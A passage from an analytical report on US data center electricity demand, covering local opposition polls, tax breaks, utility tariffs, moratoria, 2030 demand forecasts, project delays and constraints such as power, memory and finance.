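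A 25 MW limit rules out anything close to the 1 GW campus, and generating power on site doesn't help, because the limit applies to what the data center uses. But the bans are local, so they are more likely to move projects than to reduce national demand.

### How opposition grew

The best evidence on national opinion is a survey of 1,320 adult citizens, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Sixty-one percent opposed new data centers in their area, 14% supported them and 25% did neither. Opposition had been 49% in a survey that ended in March. The research company SSRS conducted the newer survey from June 16 to July 19, mostly online, and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

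Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) opposed local data centers. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70%. Views of AI's effect on the country did not change over the months when opposition rose, and people who used AI heavily opposed local data centers about as often as people who never used it. The increase in opposition therefore seems to be a reaction to the data centers more than to AI.

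Electricity prices may not be the main reason people oppose data centers. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 1,000 people from November 2025. About two-thirds expected a data center to raise local electricity prices, but concerns about quality of life were twice as important as price concerns in explaining whether people supported one. If that still holds, a company that promises to pay all its grid costs will win over only some of its opponents.

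### Jobs, taxes and tax breaks

Besides higher bills, residents object to noise, water use, diesel exhaust, the loss of farmland and subsidies. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites figures from the watchdog group Good Jobs First, including the states' own estimates that data center tax breaks lose Georgia $2.5 billion and Virginia $1.6 billion in a single year. Much of this comes from sales tax exemptions on equipment. If a campus bought $15 billion of chips and other equipment in Texas, exemption from the state's 6.25% sales tax would save it about $940 million.

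Supporters of the exemption argue that a state loses no tax revenue on a campus that would otherwise have been built elsewhere. This is true for some projects, but a developer that chose a site for its access to power might have come without the exemption. Local governments can still benefit, since the owner pays property tax on very expensive buildings and the campus adds few children to local schools. The employment case is weaker because a finished campus usually needs a few hundred workers at most, although construction can employ thousands for a few years.

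President Trump has argued that communities that block data centers are choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has said that "no one's electric bill has gone up because of a data center" (Plautz and Marshall, *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*, 2026). PJM's capacity auctions make that claim untenable. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's claim that demand growth drives prices down is true only where the grid has spare capacity.

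The industry's argument is stronger in Virginia, where research cited by AEI, a conservative think tank, found that data centers had so far paid their own way but might not continue to do so without policy changes. Microsoft has pledged not to seek property tax breaks or let its data centers raise other customers' electricity rates.

### Minimum payments

Special tariffs for large customers, like Ohio Power's with its 85% minimum payment, are meant to make such promises enforceable. A minimum payment protects other customers if demand falls short and gives the utility more confidence to order transformers and build lines. It can also deter smaller developers that can't afford the commitment.

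Dominion Energy has told its regulator that these tariffs can't remove the risk that a customer will leave, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). A contract might last 12 years, but a transmission line lasts 40 or more, and a bankrupt customer may stop paying long before the contract ends. Requiring cash or a bank guarantee in advance reduces the risk but costs the developer more.

Federal efforts have been softer. In July 2026, the White House expanded its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which large data center operators are expected to fund the power plants and grid equipment they need. HEC Paris (2026) reports that the pledge covers 80% of the electricity delivered to US homes and businesses, but it is voluntary. Two days before the expansion, a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centers pay their own costs,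 but would not require them to adopt any.

"Bring your own power" rules also add supply. In Zhou and colleagues' model, gas plants beside data centers nearly halve the increase in household costs. But if those plants cost 50% more to build than plants elsewhere, the model adds almost as much transmission as it does without them.

### Moratoria

A moratorium reduces new demand quickly and gives officials time to write rules, but it adds no power plants or lines. It may delay their construction, because investors are less willing to finance a plant when its main customer can't get a permit. A short pause with a fixed end date would do less harm than an open-ended one.

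According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers by the time it published its survey. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a state moratorium, MultiState reports. Legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 data center bills in 2026, almost double the previous year's number, according to CBPP (2026), a policy research group.

A moratorium in Texas matters more than one in a small state because so many developers want to build there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The legislature next meets in January 2027. If it keeps the moratorium in place, some projects will move to other states and raise demand on those grids.

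### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The new power they can use soonest is investigation. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Subpoenas could expose the confidential contracts that hide who pays for grid upgrades, but they would have little direct effect on supply.

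New laws are harder, because President Trump can veto them and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The cost-allocation bill has the best prospects because its committee vote was unanimous, but supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends. Congress could speed up supply by making interstate transmission lines easier to approve. It could also slow on-site gas plants by resisting exemptions from air pollution rules, but more data centers would then have to wait for the grid.

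States will still make most decisions about household bills and many decisions about tax breaks. Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned to end Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers, but only the Texas legislature can repeal it.

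## What other forecasts and project delays say about 2030

Forecasters independent of Howden also expect data centers to take a much larger share of US electricity by 2030. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), from the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. This is the widest range among recent forecasts. S&P Global Ratings expects about 14%, according to its report *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*.

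*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, models data centers reaching 10% of US generation in its main case and 14% if their annual growth rate is 30% higher. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), from Rob Gramlich's consulting firm Grid Strategies, instead adds up utilities' own forecasts. Utilities expected data centers to add about 90 GW to peak demand by 2030.

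| Forecast | Date | Measure | Method | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 2026 | Share of electricity used | Operating, unfinished and announced sites, state by state | 9–17% in 2030 |
| S&P Global Ratings | 2026 | Share of power demand | Company projection | About 14% in 2030 |
| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | Share of electricity generated | Energy model with two growth rates | 10–14% in 2030 |
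| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | Share of electricity used | Equipment shipments and power use per device | 6.7–12% in 2028 |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | Growth in peak demand | Sum of utility forecasts, compared with other estimates | 65–90 GW from 2025 to 2030 |
| S&P Global | June 2026 | Data center capacity | 451 Research projection | 152 GW in 2030 |

The percentages are all shares of electricity, so they aren't directly comparable to Howden's 5%, which is a share of grid capacity. S&P Global Ratings doesn't define "power demand", but its 5% for 2025 matches EPRI's share of electricity used, so both figures most likely use the same measure.

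Berkeley Lab's projection is the oldest in the table, though Arshad still cited its upper figure in November 2026. It has held up well so far. If data centers' share of US electricity grows at a steady rate from 5% in 2025 to 14% in 2030, they will use about 410 TWh in 2028, a little below the middle of Berkeley Lab's range of 325 to 580 TWh.

### How the forecasts fit with total demand

Forecasts of total US electricity use give a rough check on these shares. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects total use to grow by close to 2% a year through 2030 (*The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*). The country used about 4,200 TWh in 2025, so growth of 2% a year would add about 440 TWh by 2030.

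If data centers' share was 5% in 2025, they used about 210 TWh. If they took the whole 440 TWh increase the IEA expects in total consumption, leaving all other use flat, they would use 650 TWh in 2030, or 14% of the total. For data centers to reach EPRI's 17%, other customers would have to use less electricity than they do now, unless total consumption grows faster than the IEA expects.

The US Energy Information Administration expects US electricity consumption to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). It expects use by the commercial sector, which includes data centers, to grow by 3.7% (about 55 TWh) in 2026 and 2.8% (about 43 TWh) in 2027. Data centers alone would need to add almost 90 TWh a year on average to reach 14% of US electricity demand by 2030.

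Other forecasters expect total electricity demand to grow faster. *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026) reports that the consulting firm ICF projects a 39% increase in US electricity use by 2035. That is more than 3% a year, which would make EPRI's high case possible. Utilities' combined forecasts imply growth of 5.7% a year. Still, a data center share of 10% to 14% looks more likely than 17%, because 17% would require both a very fast data center buildout and much faster growth in total demand than either the IEA or the US government expects.

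### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree on how much electricity data centers use now. S&P Global Ratings' 5% is about 210 TWh, but 451 Research, another part of S&P Global, puts US data center consumption in 2025 at 366 TWh, or nearly 9%. S&P Global Ratings expects consumption to triple by 2030 and 451 Research expects it to double, but because they start from different figures, both forecasts fall between 640 and 730 TWh.

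The forecasts also start from different evidence. Utilities rely heavily on customers' requests, many of which are speculative or duplicates. St. John reported in *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights* that Grid Strategies concluded utilities may be overstating demand by as much as 40%. A forecast based on chip shipments avoids double counting, since a chip can run in only one place, but the forecaster has to guess how many chips will stay in the United States and how much power each will need.

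Grid Strategies based its 40% discount partly on a chip forecast of 65 GW by the investment bank TD Cowen and on Cleanview's count of about 60 GW of scheduled projects. Neither is a strong test of the utilities' 90 GW figure. TD Cowen made its forecast in mid-2024, before much of the recent growth in spending, and Cleanview counted only projects due to start before 2029. A newer projection by S&P Global is closer to the utilities' figure. The company put US data center capacity at 62 GW in March 2026 and expects 152 GW by 2030, an increase of 90 GW. Capacity is usually higher than peak demand, so this projection doesn't fully support the utilities' figure, but it does suggest that a 40% discount is too large.

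Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours adds another source of error, because forecasters have to assume a load factor, meaning average use as a percentage of peak demand. Grid Strategies reports that large data centers served by Dominion Energy in Virginia had a load factor of 82% in 2024, while utilities' forecasts imply 96% for all new demand. The 451 Research figures for 2025 imply about 65%. An extra 90 GW would use very different amounts of electricity at these rates:

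| Load factor | Electricity used by 90 GW in a year |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 510 TWh |
| 80% | about 630 TWh |
| 96% | about 760 TWh |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 250 TWh, which is more than all US data centers used in 2025 if they accounted for 5% of US electricity use.

Efficiency is even harder to predict. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centers worldwide used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures describe the same kind of work, those data centers did about 15 times as much work as the year before. People are also moving to uses that need more energy. Generating video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

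While chips are scarce, better efficiency may not reduce electricity use. Data center owners will run every chip they can get, so a more efficient model lets them serve more customers with the same power. Efficiency would hold electricity use down only if it improved as fast as demand for computing grew, as it did in the early 2010s.

The date of a forecast can matter as much as its method. EPRI's new range for 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one. Ben Levitt of S&P Global said that utilities had raised their demand forecasts by about 30% a quarter on average since early 2024, a pace that nearly triples a forecast in a year. Utilities now expect 700 TWh of new data center demand within five years, and Levitt said they were building it into their plans rather than just listing it as possible. Added to today's demand of about 210 TWh, that would bring the total to about 910 TWh, which is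 above even EPRI's high case if total electricity demand grows at the IEA's rate.

### How many projects are running late

Kathryn Burke of Marsh told Fortune that she expected about 50% to 60% of data center projects to take longer than the one to two years developers plan for. Her figure is an expert's judgment, not a count of delayed projects, and Marsh, like Howden, sells insurance advice to developers.

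A count by the energy data firm Currence supports the same conclusion. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Currence tracks 777 projects of more than 50 MW, possibly including some outside the United States. In 2025, more than a quarter of expected capacity missed its completion date, and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW for 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction by July.

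Currence estimates that 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity will be late. Based on its own figures, the share could be higher. It found no visible construction on 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, and says a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. A project that hasn't broken ground by July is very unlikely to open by December. Currence may be allowing for construction it can't see, or for developers fitting out existing buildings.

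Many of the delays come from schedules that were never realistic. In October 2025, Grid Strategies found 16 data centers of at least 1 GW, totaling nearly 30 GW, that were scheduled to open in 2026 or 2027. Only about half had begun construction. Large campuses also open in stages, so a project can open on time and still add much less demand than its announced size.

Government decisions could add to the delays. In August, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported BloombergNEF's estimate that Texas's pause on data center permits put 20% of planned US capacity at risk of delay. The analysts said the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted. None of these estimates separates projects that will open late from those that will never open, and developers have little reason to announce a cancellation if they can call it a postponement.

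Even so, a lot of capacity is opening. US data centers' draw from the grid rose by nearly 13 GW in 2025, according to 451 Research. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI data centers worldwide more than tripled in 18 months. In *Reports* in August, Vincent (2026) summarized research by Synergy Research, the property company JLL and the Uptime Institute, which found that construction and investment were still accelerating despite shortages of power and workers.

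A simple calculation shows how much delays could affect 2030. To go from 62 GW in March 2026 to 152 GW by the end of 2030, developers would need to open about 19 GW a year. If 60% of that capacity opened two years late, the total in 2030 would be short by:

0.6 × 19 GW × 2 years ≈ 23 GW

That leaves about 129 GW, still more than double the capacity in March 2026, even with delays on the scale that Burke and Currence describe. The shortfall would be somewhat larger if developers planned to open more capacity toward the end of the decade, and smaller if 451 Research already allowed for delays, but capacity would still grow in either case.

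### The IEA's November 2026 outlook

The IEA reached a similar conclusion for the whole world. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on November 19, projected that data centers would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, twice as much as now (reported in Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection is based on policies that governments have already adopted or announced (IEA, *The Stated Policies Scenario*, 2026).

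The IEA warned that AI's growth was straining grids and disrupting equipment supplies. It still raised its 2030 projection slightly, from 950 TWh earlier in the year to 1,000 TWh, even as those problems continued. Reaching that level from 485 TWh in 2025 would take growth of about 16% a year, compared with the 17% that the IEA recorded in 2025.

In the same outlook, the IEA counted fewer than 100 large AI projects that together would need 50 GW, about as much as Britain's peak demand. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report, planned data centers in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets now use at their peak if developers built them all. So in projecting a doubling, the IEA assumes that many proposed projects will be late, smaller than announced or never built.

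BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that world data center demand will almost quadruple to 2,354 TWh by 2035. If demand grows at a steady percentage rate from 2025, it would reach roughly 1,200 TWh in 2030, about a fifth above the IEA's figure. Latitude Media reported that BloombergNEF has also nearly doubled its US forecast.

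The IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for large US data centers by 2030. Most of that would have to come from plants on the public grid, because the agency's earlier report put on-site gas power for data centers at 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even the top of that range is a quarter of the off-grid power in Howden's 2030 scenario. The IEA found that developers had started land clearing or construction on about a fifth of US on-site gas projects. It also found that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to have reliable power.

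### Is power the main limit?

Power shortages could hold back data centers even with many new plants on the way. Bank of America analysts project that data center demand will outgrow utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). ICF expects 445 GW of new supply to come online by 2030. The two estimates are compatible if Bank of America left out plants that independent companies are building, which make up much of the new solar and battery capacity.

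ICF's 445 GW is also more than will be available when supplies are tight. If half were solar farms and half four-hour batteries, planners could count on about 150 GW by PJM's ratings. That would cover most of the 166 GW that utilities expect all their customers to add to peak demand, but only if no old plants closed and the new ones were built where the power was needed. ICF finds that neither PJM nor the main Texas grid has spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027, and those two grids serve the country's largest data center markets.

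Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, introduced the IEA's outlook with the line "The real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids." The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes a wider set of near-term limits on growth, including shortages of gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computer parts, as well as slow approvals.

Memory is the clearest alternative to power as the main limit on AI data center growth. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last through at least the end of 2027. If manufacturers could make enough memory for 10 GW of new AI data centers in a year, while utilities and on-site plants could power 15 GW, 5 GW of them would have electricity but no chips. Faster grid connections wouldn't increase the total in operation.

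The reverse has also happened. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a lack of powered buildings could leave the company with chips it couldn't plug in. Power can limit one company while memory limits another, since the first may have reserved chips years ahead and the second may have secured a good site. For the country overall, memory could well matter as much as power until 2028. After that, power is the more likely constraint, because manufacturers can usually expand a memory factory faster than a region can build new power plants and transmission lines.

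The electricians who wire data centers also build substations and power plants, so hiring more of them for one kind of project can delay another. A worker shortage lengthens schedules and raises wages, but developers can pay crews to travel. Martucci reported in September 2026 that developers were also getting around obstacles by accepting flexible power arrangements and using technologies they had once thought too unwieldy.

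Money has been plentiful so far. S&P Global expects Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to make about $640 billion in capital investments in 2026, almost double their 2025 total. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that data center spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028. Citigroup expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029, according to Arshad.

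The IEA says these sums are too large for technology companies to pay from their own funds, so growth now depends on what lenders and investors expect to earn. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) likewise names business fundamentals as a serious challenge for AI companies, along with energy supply and local acceptance.

Finance limits data center construction less than power does at present, but it is the more plausible cause of an abrupt halt before 2030. A power shortage affects some sites more than others, but if investors lose confidence in AI profits, developers could cancel projects everywhere at once, including those that already have power.

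### Moving computing to places with spare power

Many developers already avoid crowded grids by building in other states, a shift EPRI also found. Building elsewhere suits AI training best, because no customer is waiting for an immediate reply.

Distance matters little even for many services whose users are waiting for a response. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between Virginia and a data center 6,000 kilometers away in Norway takes about 60 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice. But financial trading and some other services need nearby computers, and some customers have legal reasons to keep their data in the country.

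Some power plants in the European Union seem to have output to spare, since the IEA doesn't expect electricity demand there to return to its 2021 level before 2028. But a data center still needs a grid connection, and places such as Ireland already restrict new ones. Building abroad can also bring higher electricity prices or security risks, such as the drone strikes that hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. China had 34 GW of data center capacity in March 2026, more than half the US total, but US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips there.

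Moving data centers abroad also can't relieve a shortage of memory, chips or turbines, because manufacturers sell them worldwide. Moving a campus from Virginia to Norway would reduce US demand in 2030 but leave the IEA's world total almost unchanged.
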